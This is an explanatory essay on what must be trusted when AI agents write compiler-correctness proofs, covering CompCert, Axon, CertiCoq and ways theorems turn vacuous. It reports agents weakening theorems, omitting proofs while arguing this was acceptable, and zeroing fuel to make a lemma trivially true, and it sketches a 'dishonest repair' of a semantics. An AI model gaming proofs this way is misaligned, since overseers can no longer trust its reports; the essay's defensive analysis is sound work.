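# What must be trusted when an AI writes the proof that a compiler is correct

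## What a compiler-correctness theorem says and what a proof checker confirms

A compiler translates a program from the language it was written in into instructions that a machine can run. The most troublesome compiler bugs cause miscompilation, in which the compiler accepts a correct program and, without warning, produces code that does something else. Yang and colleagues, whose results are quoted in the manual of the C compiler CompCert, spent two and a half years testing C compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tried silently generated wrong code for some valid input. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, by the investment firm Paradigm, reports that a compiler bug led to a smart-contract hack of more than $50 million in July 2023.

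A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that the code it produces behaves as the source program allows. The first proof that a compiler was correct, for arithmetic expressions, dates from 1967, and a mechanised version followed in 1972. For decades such proofs remained slow work for specialists. The best-known result is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA wrote and proved correct in Rocq (formerly Coq). Rocq is a proof assistant, a program in which people state definitions and theorems and have their proofs checked. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years.

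In 2026 coding agents began to do this work in days or weeks. Four projects show the range:

- Axon compiles a small Fortran-like language to ARM assembly, and a coding agent wrote all of it in the proof assistant Lean, from the language definition to the proofs, as Rinard describes in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026).
- CompCert4Lean is a port of CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean, which parallel agents finished in about six weeks under one expert's direction, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*.
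- CertiCoq (now CertiRocq) compiles Rocq's own programming language, and an agent wrote the correctness proof for one of its passes in about 96 hours, as Paraskevopoulou reports in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026).
- Solidus, a project of Paradigm, compiles Yul, an intermediate language for Ethereum smart contracts, to the bytecode of the Ethereum virtual machine, with compiler and proof both in Lean.

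No human wrote or read any of Solidus's code, and Rinard did not examine Axon's proofs. A grader, meaning someone who has to decide whether to rely on such a compiler, therefore needs to know exactly what the theorem covers and what the proof checker has confirmed.

### Semantics and observable behaviour

Whether compiled code is right depends on what the source program means. A proof therefore needs a semantics for both the source language and the target language. A semantics is a mathematical definition of how programs run and what an observer can see them do. In CompCert's *Module Smallstep*, it consists mainly of a set of states, a relation that holds between two states when the program can step from one to the other, and a choice of which states are initial and which are final. Each step carries a trace, the list of input and output events it produces, which is empty for most steps.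 A "big-step" semantics instead goes straight from a program to its result. Axon uses the big-step style for its source language, in roughly 200 lines of Lean, and the step-by-step style for its assembly language, in roughly 500.

These definitions are much shorter than the proofs that rely on them. Axon has about 31,000 lines of theorems. In the first version of CompCert, 10 percent of the 42,000 lines defined the languages and 76 percent were proof. A reader can get through the definitions in a day or two, which matters because nobody can prove them correct the way one proves a compiler correct. CompCert's C semantics is its developers' reading of the ISO standard, which is written in English, and its assembly semantics are their reading of processor manuals. Rinard (2026) likewise notes in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* that Axon's machine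 model can't be proved correct without a formal model of the actual hardware, and that any deviation from the real machine can lead to a miscompilation.

A semantics also settles what counts as visible. CompCert's *Whole-program behaviors* lists four outcomes for a run:

- it terminates with an exit code;
- it runs forever and at some point falls silent;
- it runs forever and keeps performing input and output;
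- it goes wrong, which means that it reaches a state for which the semantics has no rule.

Each outcome comes with a trace of events. The events are calls to input and output functions, and reads and writes of volatile variables, which may stand for hardware devices. The trace does not include running time or memory use, so compiled code that took a thousand times longer than it should would have the same observable behaviour.

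Other projects define behaviour differently. An Axon program can halt with certain values in its declared variables, stop on a division by zero, stop on an out-of-bounds array access, or run forever. Division by zero is therefore a visible outcome that the compiled code must reproduce, whereas in C it is undefined behaviour. Solidus compares the outputs of the source and compiled programs and ignores memory layout and gas, the metered cost of running a contract. "The same behaviour" has a different meaning in each of these theorems, which can be found only in the definitions.

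### CompCert's theorem, term by term

Semantic preservation requires every observable behaviour of the compiled program to be one that the source program allows. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy rejects the stronger requirement that the two programs have exactly the same behaviours as too strong to be usable. C leaves the order of evaluation inside an expression open, so one C program can have several permitted behaviours, and a compiler has to choose one. Optimisers also delete computations whose results are not used. If the deleted computation was a division by zero, the source program goes wrong and the compiled code does not.

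CompCert's top-level theorem, which stands in CompCert's *Module Complements*, has this shape with an allowance for programs that go wrong. Write p ⇓ b for "program p can run with behaviour b". In lightly simplified notation:

    ∀ p, a, b:   compile(p) = OK(a)  and  a ⇓ b
                 ⟹  ∃ b′:  p ⇓ b′  and  (b = b′  or  b improves on b′)

In words, the theorem is that for every C program p, assembly program a and behaviour b, if the compiler turns p into a without reporting an error, and a can run with behaviour b, then C allows p some behaviour b′ that b either equals or improves on.

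*For every p, a and b.* The theorem covers programs that nobody has written yet. No amount of testing gives that.

The theorem applies only when *compile(p) = OK(a)*, meaning that the compiler translated program p into program a instead of returning an error message. CompCert rejects programs with type errors and functions with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables, which no 32-bit target could run. Leroy notes that a compiler that always fails counts as verified under this definition, "although useless", and he leaves it to testing to determine how often a compiler succeeds.

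The notation *a ⇓ b* means that a has behaviour b according to the assembly semantics. Both p and a are syntax trees, which are data structures inside the proof assistant. The theorem covers only what happens after the parser has read the C file and before the assembler and linker produce something that a processor can load.

*There is a b′ with p ⇓ b′.* One permitted source behaviour is enough. This is where the freedom over evaluation order enters.

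*b improves on b′* means that either the two behaviours are equal, or b′ goes wrong after some trace t and b begins with t. For example, if a program prints a line and then reaches undefined behaviour, its compiled version must still print the line, but the theorem allows any behaviour after that. If the source program cannot go wrong, the second case never applies, so b is one of the behaviours of p.

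If an engineer has proved that a C program never goes wrong and that every run meets some further requirement on its behaviour, the theorem implies that every run of the assembly code meets that requirement too. CompCert is attractive for safety-critical software because nobody has to repeat the analysis on the compiled code. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), for instance, describes its use on generated C code for nuclear instrumentation and control.

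### Simulation

A proof about all runs of all programs proceeds one step at a time. Whoever writes the proof chooses a relation S ∼ T between source states S and target states T, which holds when T corresponds to S at that point in the run.

A forward simulation proof is built around a square diagram. The top edge is the relation S₁ ∼ T₁ between a source state S₁ on the left and a target state T₁ on the right. The left edge is one step of the source program from S₁ to S₂, with trace t. Given these two edges, the proof must show that there is a state T₂ such that the target program can run from T₁ to T₂ with the same trace t (the right edge) and S₂ ∼ T₂ (the bottom edge). The bottom edge of one square is the top edge of the next, so the squares stack to cover a whole run. The proof also shows that initial states correspond and that corresponding final states return the same result.

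Choosing the relation takes most of the thought. Leroy's example is register allocation, the pass that replaces an unlimited supply of temporary variables with the few registers and stack slots of a real machine. The relation that works requires a temporary to hold the same value as its assigned location only when the program may still read that value. Requiring this of every temporary at all times is a natural first attempt, but it prevents two temporaries from sharing a register even when the program needs them at different times, and sharing is the purpose of the pass. Leroy describes the rest of the proof as a routine inspection of cases once the right relation is chosen.

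The target program may take several steps for one source step, or none. If it could take none without limit, a source program that loops forever could correspond to a target program that had already halted. CompCert's definition prevents this by requiring some measure to decrease each time the target takes no step, and the measure cannot decrease forever.

A backward simulation shows that source steps account for each step of the target. The theorem needs this direction because semantic preservation concerns every behaviour of the compiled program. Forward proofs are easier to write because each source construct gives one case, whereas compiled code can be halfway through a sequence of instructions, in a state that matches no source state. But a forward simulation alone shows only that the target *can* do what the source does, without ruling out other behaviours.

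Determinism closes that gap. If the target has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, showing that one behaviour matches the source shows that all of them do. CompCert's *Module Compiler* contains the full argument. It combines the forward simulations of the separate passes into one, from a version of C with a fixed evaluation order down to assembly, and uses the determinism of assembly to convert the result into a backward simulation. A separate backward simulation connects full C, which leaves the evaluation order open, to the fixed-order version.

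Some passes do not fit the square. The agent's proof for CertiCoq is modelled on an earlier human proof for a closely related pass that inserts function calls of its own. Paraskevopoulou explains that the target program in that pass would have to step backwards to reach the translation of the next source state. The proof instead relates target expressions that evaluate to corresponding results. This matters to a grader mainly because the form of the theorem depends on the technique, and the agent's theorem covers only source programs that terminate.

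### A compiler small enough to prove by hand

A toy compiler has all the same parts. Its source language consists of expressions built from whole numbers, addition and division. The source semantics has three rules:

- A number n yields n.
- If e₁ yields x and e₂ yields y, then e₁ + e₂ yields x + y.
- If e₁ yields x, e₂ yields y and y is not zero, then e₁ / e₂ yields x / y, rounded towards zero.

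No rule covers a zero divisor, so 1 / 0 yields nothing. That is undefined behaviour in miniature.

The target is a stack machine with three instructions. *push n* puts n on top of the stack. *add* removes the top two numbers and puts back their sum. *div* removes the top number y and the number x beneath it, and puts back x / y. If y is zero, the machine gets stuck and the run does not end normally.

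The compiler turns n into *push n*. For e₁ + e₂ it produces the code for e₁, then the code for e₂, then *add*, and for division it does the same with *div*. The expression 2 + 6 / 3 becomes *push 2, push 6, push 3, div, add*, which leaves 4 on the stack. If either part fails to compile, so does the whole. This compiler has no reason to fail, but the statement keeps the condition so that it has the form of CompCert's:

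    if compile(e) = OK(c) and running c ends with v on the stack,
    then the source semantics allows e to yield v

The run starts from an empty stack. The proof is by induction on the expression, assuming the result for the parts and deriving it for the whole. The induction fails in this form because the code for e₂ starts with the value of e₁ already on the stack. The solution is to prove a stronger statement for every starting stack s: if the code for e runs to its end from s, it leaves s unchanged with one number v on top, and e yields v.

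For the addition case, suppose the code for e₁ + e₂ runs to its end from s. The code has no jumps, so the run splits into three parts. The code for e₁ runs first and, by the assumption about e₁, leaves x on top of s, where e₁ yields x. The code for e₂ then runs from that larger stack and, by the assumption about e₂, leaves y on top of x, where e₂ yields y. Finally, *add* removes y and x and leaves x + y on top of s. Since e₁ yields x and e₂ yields y, e₁ + e₂ yields x + y by the second source rule. Taking s to be empty gives the theorem.

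Course slides on verified compilation at IRISA, a French computing laboratory, use the same strengthening for a language with variables and addition. Their theorem is an equation between the result of executing the code on any stack and that same stack with the expression's value on top. The equation also guarantees that the code finishes. If the language included division, such an equation would need a value for 1 / 0.

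### What the checker confirms

In Rocq and Lean, a finished proof is a piece of data, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows by the rules of the logic and the whole proves the stated theorem. The kernel applies the same check whether a human or a language model wrote the proof, which makes it reasonable to let an agent write proofs that nobody reads. The check is also easy to repeat, and Rocq runs it again each time someone builds CompCert from source.

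So the kernel confirms that the proof fits the statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what people intended. Suppose an agent had written the toy compiler's source rule so that e₁ + e₂ yields x − y, and had also defined *add* to subtract. The proof of the addition case would still work almost word for word, because it requires only that the two definitions agree and uses no fact about addition. If the agent had made the mistake in only one definition, the proof would have failed and exposed it.

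Axon contains a mild case of this. ARM processors have an instruction that multiplies, adds and rounds once at the end. Axon's source semantics and machine model both define the operation as a multiplication followed by an addition, with rounding after each. The two definitions agree, so the proof holds, though Rinard acknowledges that they do not match the hardware bit for bit.

The people who run these projects differ in how plainly they state the limits of proof checking. Wang and colleagues warn that Lean can check a proof of a mistranslated statement, since the check does not show whether the translation kept the meaning. Paradigm's contest page for Solidus, *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026), tells entrants that a rewrite is correct by construction once the proof check passes. Paradigm's announcement of the same project is a better guide, because it says entrants will probably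 be able to exploit subtle gaps in the verification to introduce undetected problems.

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the theorem to mean that the running compiler is correct. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, credits the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. It also gives Kumar's classification, which separates formal models (of a processor, say) from components without a model, such as a linker or operating system, and from the tools that check the proof. Leroy's list for CompCert had four entries: the semantics of the source and target languages; the unverified parser, assembler and linker; the tools that turn the Rocq functions into a running program; and Rocq itself. He thought Rocq was probably the least concern and the semantics perhaps the most delicate. AI authorship gives no reason to reverse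 that order, because an agent can write or alter every definition on which the proof rests, but it cannot get a false proof accepted unless the kernel has a bug.

An AI can prove less than it was asked to without bad intent. When Axon's proofs became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened a theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left out part of the proof and argued that the omission was acceptable.

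1. The statement. The toy theorem with the extra condition "e contains no division" would pass the checker just as easily and cover much less.
2. The two semantics, source and target, including the choice of what counts as observable.
3. Admitted lemmas, whose proofs the author left out and which the system treats as proved. Rocq marks them *Admitted* and Lean marks them *sorry*.
4. Axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof and on which later proofs may rest.
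5. The path to executable code. The theorem concerns a mathematical function from syntax trees to syntax trees. A parser, a printer, an assembler and a linker stand between that function and the file that runs, and so does whatever turned the function into a program in the first place, which in Rocq is a translation to OCaml called extraction.

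## How a proved theorem can say nothing or too little

Small changes to the toy compiler's definitions can turn its correctness theorem into one that is still true and no longer of any use. It helps to write the theorem with a letter K in place of the compiler, so that one can ask which other compilers would pass:

    Correct(K):  for every e, c and v,
                 if K(e) = OK(c) and running c ends with v on the stack,
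                 then the source semantics allows e to yield v

Such a theorem is vacuous when nothing ever meets its conditions, or when its conclusion would hold whatever the compiler did.

### Compilers that pass without compiling

The simplest useless compiler reports an error every time:

    compile(e) = Error      for every e

For a compiler that always returns *Error*, the correctness theorem has a one-line proof. *Error* and *OK(c)* are different values, so the condition compile(e) = OK(c) is false for every e and c, and an implication with a false condition is true. CompCert's theorem would also hold for such a compiler.

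A less extreme version is more likely in practice. An agent that cannot finish the division case of the proof could remove the case by changing the compiler to return *Error* for any expression that contains a division. Adding checks is also a legitimate way to complete a proof. Rinard reports that when Axon's agent got stuck on a difficult or false lemma, the solution was often to add checks elsewhere in the compiler that made the lemma easy to prove. But each new check on the source program can make the compiler reject more programs, and the correctness theorem holds however few it still accepts.

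The remedy is a totality theorem:

    for every well-formed e there is a c with compile(e) = OK(c)

Totality is easy to prove by induction for the toy compiler. It is much harder to prove for a compiler that relies on an untrusted component and rejects the component's output when a check fails. Leroy points out that no checker can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so a sound checker must sometimes reject correct output. Totality then cannot be proved unless the compiler has a fallback.

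Totality still lets through a compiler that produces the same bad code for everything:

    compile(e) = OK(push 1, push 0, div)      for every e

The machine gets stuck at *div*, so no run of this code finishes and Correct(K) is vacuously true. The toy theorem, as stated in the previous section, therefore holds for a compiler that crashes every program. The stronger version used in the induction, which covers every starting stack, also holds, because this code gets stuck from any stack.

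CompCert's statement excludes this compiler. It counts getting stuck as a behaviour, called going wrong, and CompCert's library contains a theorem that every program has at least one behaviour, so the main theorem cannot hold merely because an assembly program has none. If the C program cannot go wrong, the assembly program cannot either. The proof ensures this through a condition called progress, which is part of CompCert's definition of backward simulation. Progress requires that if a source state is safe, the corresponding target state is either final or able to take a step. A source state is safe if every state it can silently reach is final or able to take a step. Another condition requires the target program to have a starting state whenever the source program has one.

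Compiled code that loops forever instead of returning a result also fails, because running forever is another of CompCert's behaviours and the source program would have to be able to do so too.

The toy theorem needs a second half to give the same protection:

    if compile(e) = OK(c) and the source semantics allows e to yield v,
    then running c ends with v on the stack

Leroy's 2009 paper states CompCert's correctness in this forward direction, which suffices when the target language is deterministic. Without determinism, the forward half can hold even for incorrect code. For example, if the machine's definition let every run end with any number, "running c can end with v" would be true of any code. The forward half is therefore worthless if the target semantics permits too much, as the original half is if the source semantics does.

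### Conditions that nothing meets

A theorem can also lose its content through an extra hypothesis. Let depth(e) be the number of stack slots that the code for e needs, and add the condition that the machine has enough of them:

    if depth(e) ≤ limit and compile(e) = OK(c) and running c ends with v,
    then the source semantics allows e to yield v

    limit = 0

Limiting the stack is reasonable, because real machines have finite stacks. But even a single number needs one slot, so no expression meets a limit of 0. The proof checker accepts two different proofs of the theorem with this condition added. One derives a contradiction from the condition. The other is the proof of the original theorem, which doesn't use the condition.

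*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a case from a project in which AI agents translate formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. One formula concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A model translated the Lean statement back into English, and another model judged the result faithful to the original. Only a review of the proof showed that the hypotheses about the completeness and ordering of the zeros contradicted each other. Any statement can be proved from contradictory hypotheses, so the formula could be proved from them whether or not it was true.

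In response, they built a mechanical check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque proposition, one with no properties Lean can use, and reruns the same proof. If Lean still accepts the proof, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

Engineers met the same problem in specifications long before language models wrote any. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the work to Beer and colleagues, who in 2001 described properties that passed a model checker for the wrong reason and gave an efficient way to detect them. (A model checker tests a property against every possible run of a system's model.) *LASA* (2025), which deals with hardware properties written by language models, gives the example "always, if p holds, then eventually q holds". If p never occurs, the property is true, but the engineer learns nothing about q. The classic test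 substitutes *true* and then *false* for a part of the property. If the verdict is the same both times, that part had no influence on it. Commercial model checkers now routinely run such a test.

On the toy compiler, the check with the opaque conclusion would catch the compiler that always reports an error, because the one-line proof works for any conclusion. It would catch the stack limit of 0 only if the proof used the contradiction. The old proof, which never uses the extra condition, depends on the real conclusion and so passes, although the theorem is just as empty. The check on Lean proofs examines one particular proof, so a long-winded proof can hide the problem, whereas the substitution test from model checking examines the property against the system.

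A concrete example is more reliable. The grader requires a proof that the expression 2 + 6 / 3 meets every hypothesis and that its code ends with 4 on the stack. If the limit is 0, no such proof exists. The example should use every construct of the language, because the single number 2 would meet the hypotheses even if the theorem excluded division. CompCert's main theorem assumes only that compilation succeeds and a run exists, so it has few places where this fault could occur.

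Mei and Douglas also combined the vacuity check with numerical tests and two kinds of review by language models, and tested the combination on 471 statements about special functions. It passed 105 statements, of which 5 were wrong, while a single model acting as judge passed 178, of which 28 were wrong. However, the combined method flagged 45 percent of the correct statements, compared with 18 percent for the single judge. These figures do not isolate the effect of the vacuity check, but they suggest that a grader who wants few false acceptances has to expect a good deal of extra review.

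### Semantics that do the compiler's work

The compiler and the statement can both be in order while the definitions beneath them are not. Add one rule to the toy source semantics:

    for every e and v:  e yields v

The three proper rules are still there, and a reader who checks them will find them correct. But the new rule allows 2 + 2 to yield 5, and it makes the conclusion of Correct(K) provable for every compiler K without examining its code. A similar flaw could arise by accident if someone wrote the addition rule as "if e₁ yields x and e₂ yields y, then e₁ + e₂ yields z" and forgot to require z = x + y.

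Either mistake shows up when someone tries to prove that the source semantics is deterministic, meaning that if e yields v and e yields w, then v = w. C as a whole is not deterministic, so this check applies only to CompCert's fixed-order version of C. According to CompCert's *A deterministic evaluation strategy for C*, that version first evaluates the subexpressions with side effects, from the left and from the inside out, and then evaluates the rest. CompCert has a stronger theorem for this semantics that holds in both directions, so every source behaviour that does not go wrong is also a behaviour of the assembly code. Since assembly is deterministic, the fixed-order semantics cannot allow two different results for the same inputs.

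The headline theorem about full C has no such safeguard. It requires the full semantics to permit every behavior that the fixed-order semantics permits, but it would still hold if the full semantics permitted other behaviors too. A grader can partly address this with small theorems that rule behaviors out, such as one proving that a program that returns 2 + 2 cannot return 5. A semantics that leaves too much undefined weakens the theorem in a similar way, as the next section discusses.

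A theorem can also be empty because the definition of the target machine lacks a rule, even if the compiler is correct. All code from the toy compiler begins with *push*, so if the machine's definition has no rule for *push*, every run gets stuck at once. No run ends, and the original theorem is again vacuously true. CompCert's progress condition excludes this case too, as does the second half of the toy theorem. A simpler safeguard is to execute a few programs in both semantics and compare the results.

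A semantics may need some preparation before anyone can run it, because in a proof assistant it is often a relation that only describes which steps are allowed. Axon's machine model took this form. For his later tests, Rinard had the agent write an executable version and prove it equivalent to the original. Without that proof, the tests would have exercised a different definition from the one in the theorem.

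The hardest case to catch is an instruction that is too powerful:

    compile(e) = OK(eval e)      for every e

    eval e:  if the source semantics allows e to yield v, put v on the stack

The proof is immediate in both directions. The compiler always produces code, so it is total. The source semantics is correct and deterministic, and 2 + 6 / 3 gives 4 in both the source and target semantics. Yet the compiler only wraps the source program in an instruction that no processor has. CompCert's statement does not exclude this trick, and no statement of its kind could, because the theorem relates the source language to whatever target language the definitions describe. Exposing the trick requires comparing that target language with the real machine, either by reading the list of instructions or by assembling and running the code.

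Milder forms exist in serious compilers. CompCert's assembly language contains pseudo-instructions for allocating and freeing stack space and for copying memory. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) lists the unverified code that expands them into real instructions as part of CompCert's trusted base. The semantics gives each pseudo-instruction a meaning, and a person has to check that the expansion has the same meaning. This is feasible because the operations are small and have a clear purpose, but the check gets harder the more work an instruction does in a single step.

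The same agent wrote Axon's machine model and code generator, and the model included only the instructions that the compiler uses. This made the model easier to read, but the agent alone decided what each instruction does. Two of the faults that Rinard's tests later found were in these definitions. The model gave a different result from the processor for shifts by a large number of places. It also compared floating-point numbers by treating their raw bit patterns as signed integers, which reverses the order of negative numbers. Axon's correctness proofs had passed with both faults in place. When the agent corrected the shift instruction, the existing proofs passed unchanged, so they had never depended on what a large shift does.

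### A wrong compiler that must fail

The bluntest way to empty the toy theorem is to replace its conclusion:

    if compile(e) = OK(c) and running c ends with v, then matches(e, v)

    matches(e, v) = True

The proof is a single word. In a large development, the theorem would use the name *matches*, but the definition of *matches* would be in another file, perhaps behind two or three further names, so the theorem would look reasonable. *VerusEval* (2026) examines contracts that language models write for programs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. It describes the same two failures for ordinary functions, where any program passes if the condition on the inputs is always false or the condition on the outputs is always true. CompCert's conclusion depends on the definitions of *improves*, which takes only a couple of lines, and of behaviour, and a reader can check both along with every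 definition they use.

One theorem guards against several of these faults at once. It states that a particular wrong compiler fails:

    wrong(e) = OK(push 0)      for every e

    Correct(wrong) is false

The proof uses the number 1 as its counterexample e. The wrong compiler produces *push 0*, which leaves 0 on the stack, but the source semantics does not allow 1 to yield 0. If the source semantics allowed every result, no target program could finish, a hypothesis excluded every expression, or the conclusion were True, then Correct(K) would hold for every K, including the wrong compiler, and nobody could prove that it fails.

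The safeguard only works if the negative theorem uses exactly the same definition of Correct as the positive one. Even then, it doesn't rule out the compiler that always returns *Error* or the one whose code always gets stuck, because both satisfy a good definition of Correct(K). Totality and progress are therefore still necessary, and all three checks together still don't rule out the *eval* instruction.

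Tests of specifications for ordinary functions work similarly. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) uses test cases that pair a valid input with a wrong output, which a good specification must reject. A compiler's output is itself a program, and a proof can cover all of that program's runs.

### Theorems that cover too little

A theorem can rule out some wrong programs and still miss what its users care about. The contracts in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) show how ordinary such gaps are. For a problem that asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor, the model GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which accepts 3 and 6. For a problem about finding the best rectangle, it required only a possible rectangle, not the best one. A contract from *VerusEval* requires the returned list to have minimum length but doesn't require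 it to belong to the collection S, as it should. Each of these contracts rejects some wrong programs, so a test for vacuity alone would pass it. In compiler theorems, such gaps tend to occur in a few places.

**Programs that never finish.** If a source program runs forever, the agent's theorem for CertiCoq allows the compiled program to return anything. This gap is minor for CertiCoq, because Rocq accepts only recursive functions that terminate. It would be serious for a compiler of control software, whose main loop is supposed to run until someone switches off the power. CompCert's theorem covers programs that run forever, including their endless sequences of input and output.

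The gap arose because a program compiled by the new pass can take fewer steps than its source. CertiCoq's semantics gives a program a supply of fuel, uses some at each step, and reports "out of time" when none is left. The earlier human proof for the related pass showed that whenever the source program runs out with a certain amount of fuel, the compiled program runs out with some amount at least as large. So if the source program runs out however much fuel it gets, the compiled program does too. The inequality fails for the new pass because applying one variable to another takes three steps before translation and two after it.

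Paraskevopoulou reports that the agent, instead of flagging the difficulty, removed the inequality and set the amount of fuel to zero. Every program runs out of time with no fuel, so the weakened lemma was true of any compiled program at all, and the proof checker accepted it. The change came to light when the agent reached the top-level theorem, whose proof needed the missing inequality. If the weakened lemma had been the last in the chain, no later proof would have failed. The agent also produced the counterexample with the three steps and the two, and the final theorem explicitly covers only programs that terminate.

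A theorem can be too weak because its conclusion leaves out part of what the program does. Suppose the toy theorem concluded "e yields some number" instead of "e yields v". A compiler that appends *push 1, add* to otherwise correct code would satisfy the theorem, although every result would be one too high. Leroy's paper contains a historically important theorem of this weaker kind, which requires only that if the source program never goes wrong, the compiled program never does. This guarantees memory safety, which is valuable, but it would also hold for a compiler that turned every program into one that exits immediately.

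CompCert's theorem covers a program's observable events, which do not include execution time, so it does not guarantee that a cryptographic routine's running time is independent of the key. No formal test can decide whether the list of observable events is missing something, so someone has to compare it with what the program's users rely on.

A compiler correctness theorem may cover only complete programs, but developers usually compile files one at a time and link the results. Such a theorem doesn't guarantee that two separately compiled files agree on, say, which register holds a function's first argument. CompCert has an extension which guarantees that if each C file compiles successfully and the files would link into one C program, then the assembly files also link, and the result preserves that program's behaviour. Without the guarantee that linking succeeds, a linker that always failed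 would satisfy the theorem. The extension covers only files that CompCert itself compiled. Monniaux and Six include compatibility with libraries from other compilers, including the standard library, in the trusted base.

A compiler correctness theorem can guarantee too little if it counts different values as equal. Source and target programs represent values differently, so the theorem needs a relation that defines which values match. CertiCoq's relation requires data structures to have the same outermost constructor and matching parts, but it lets any closure (a function together with the variables it has captured) match any other. The top-level theorem therefore allows a program that returns a doubling function to be compiled into one that returns a tripling function. For a list of functions, the theorem guarantees little more than the length.

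The definition follows the earlier human proof and was not a shortcut by the agent. The main lemma behind the top-level theorem uses a finer relation, in which two functions correspond only if they give corresponding results for corresponding arguments. The weakness is only in the top-level statement, and it matters little for a program whose final result is plain data. But someone who read only that statement could not tell this proof from one that used only the coarser relation.

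Wrong compilers are useful here too, if they are almost right. Each of the following should fail the theorem, and a grader can ask for a proof that it does:

- a compiler that adds one to every result;
- a compiler that replaces the loop "while true, do nothing" with an immediate exit;
- a compiler that leaves out the print commands;
- a compiler that returns a different function from the one the source program returns.

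If no proof is possible, the theorem does not cover that kind of error. The grader can then decide whether the gap is acceptable for the intended use.

### Axon's three kinds of theorem

Axon's top-level theorems were written with several of these failures in mind. They concern the verified driver, which takes a source syntax tree and returns an assembly syntax tree. Rinard divides the theorems into three kinds.

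By the characterization theorem, every run of an assembly program that the driver produces has one of Axon's four outcomes: a normal halt, one of the two errors, or running forever. Running forever means that the machine can take N steps for every number N. A program that got stuck halfway would have none of these outcomes, so the theorem serves the same purpose as CompCert's progress condition.

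Refinement means that the source program can have whichever of the four behaviours the assembly program has. If the assembly program halts, the declared variables and arrays hold the same values as in the source program. Together with characterization, refinement also rules out a machine on which no program finishes. Such a machine would have to run every program forever, so by refinement every source program would have to be able to run forever.

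The totality theorem guarantees that the driver produces an assembly program whenever the source program is well formed. Rinard explains that this theorem is needed because a driver that rejected every program would satisfy the other two. The theorem holds for Axon even though unproved code produces its optimisations, because the driver discards any optimisation that fails its check and continues with the program as it was before. The basic translation is fully proved and always succeeds.

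Totality is only as strong as the definition of "well formed". In Axon, a program is well formed if it passes the type checker, declares no variable twice, uses no reserved names and contains no goto. If the definition excluded every program, totality would also be vacuous. Axon compiles and runs the 24 Livermore benchmarks, a standard set of numerical programs, which rules that out in practice. Checking that the definition includes every program it should still requires reading it. Totality also covers compilation only as far as the syntax tree, and not the printing of that tree as text for the assembler. Rinard's later tests found comparisons with large negative constants that Axon printed as text the assembler rejected.

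None of the three theorems requires a source program to have only one behaviour. Refinement requires the compiled program to do only what the source program *can* do, so a source semantics that permitted too much would satisfy it. The protection against that is the 200 lines of definitions, which Rinard scanned but did not rigorously audit. The theorems also don't exclude a machine instruction that is too powerful. Axon's protection against that came from running its code on a real processor, first with the benchmarks and later with random sequences of instructions.

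Axon's language has commands that print text and numbers, but Rinard describes the theorem for programs that halt as a comparison of variables and arrays. By that description, a version of Axon that left out every print command would still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also matches variables to memory addresses using a layout that the compiler itself computes, so a grader has to read the definition of the layout together with the theorem. The assembly program counts as halted once it reaches a closing block of code that the unverified printer inserts, and none of the three theorems covers what that block does with the final values.

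## Undefined behaviour as permission to miscompile

CompCert's theorem has one large exemption, which lets the compiled code do anything once the C program goes wrong. The theorem does not list the states in which this happens. They are the states that the rules of the semantics don't cover, so a reader has to study the semantics to learn how much is exempt. If the semantics gives no meaning to a legitimate C program, the compiler is free to generate bad code for it, as Campbell (2012) warns in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, and the proof would still hold.

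### What the compiled program must still do

If a C program goes wrong, the compiled program must still produce the events that came before the error. CompCert also states this as a separate theorem. If every run of the C program begins with a certain list of events, so does every run of the assembly program, whether or not the C program goes wrong later. The compiler therefore may not drop a message because a bad array access comes after it. The weaker condition in Leroy's 2009 paper covered only behaviours that do not go wrong, so it would have allowed the compiler to drop the message.

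The guarantee covers only events. Storing a number in an ordinary variable is not an event, so the compiled program need not perform such a store before the error. It also need not stop at the error. CompCert's documentation notes that a C program can meet the requirement "the program goes wrong on an undefined behaviour" when its compiled version does not. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a bad array access will halt the machine.

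### One rule fewer

The toy theorem has had no such exemption so far. The code for 1 / 0 must not end with any number, and it doesn't, because the machine gets stuck. But some real processors, ARM's among them, return 0 when a program divides by zero. If *div* worked that way, the code for 1 / 0 would end with 0, the source semantics would allow no result, and the theorem would be false. The compiler could insert a test before every division, at some cost in speed. The alternative is to excuse the compiler:

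    if e has a value, compile(e) = OK(c) and running c ends with v on the stack,
    then the source semantics allows e to yield v

An expression "has a value" if the source semantics allows it to yield some number. An expression without a value goes wrong, and the theorem does not constrain the code the compiler produces for it.

Suppose an agent wants to speed up division by 2. It adds an instruction *half* to the machine, which halves the top number and rounds down, as a processor's shift instruction does. The compiler then translates e₁ / 2 into the code for e₁ followed by *half*. For 7 / 2 this gives 3, which is correct. For −7 / 2 it gives −4, but the source semantics rounds towards zero and gives −3, so the proof rightly fails. The honest repair is to add 1 to a negative number before halving it.

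There is also a dishonest repair. The source rule for division can be written as two rules that together mean the same as before:

    if e₁ yields x, e₂ yields y, y ≠ 0 and x ≥ 0, then e₁ / e₂ yields x / y, rounded towards zero
    if e₁ yields x, e₂ yields y, y ≠ 0 and x < 0, then e₁ / e₂ yields x / y, rounded towards zero

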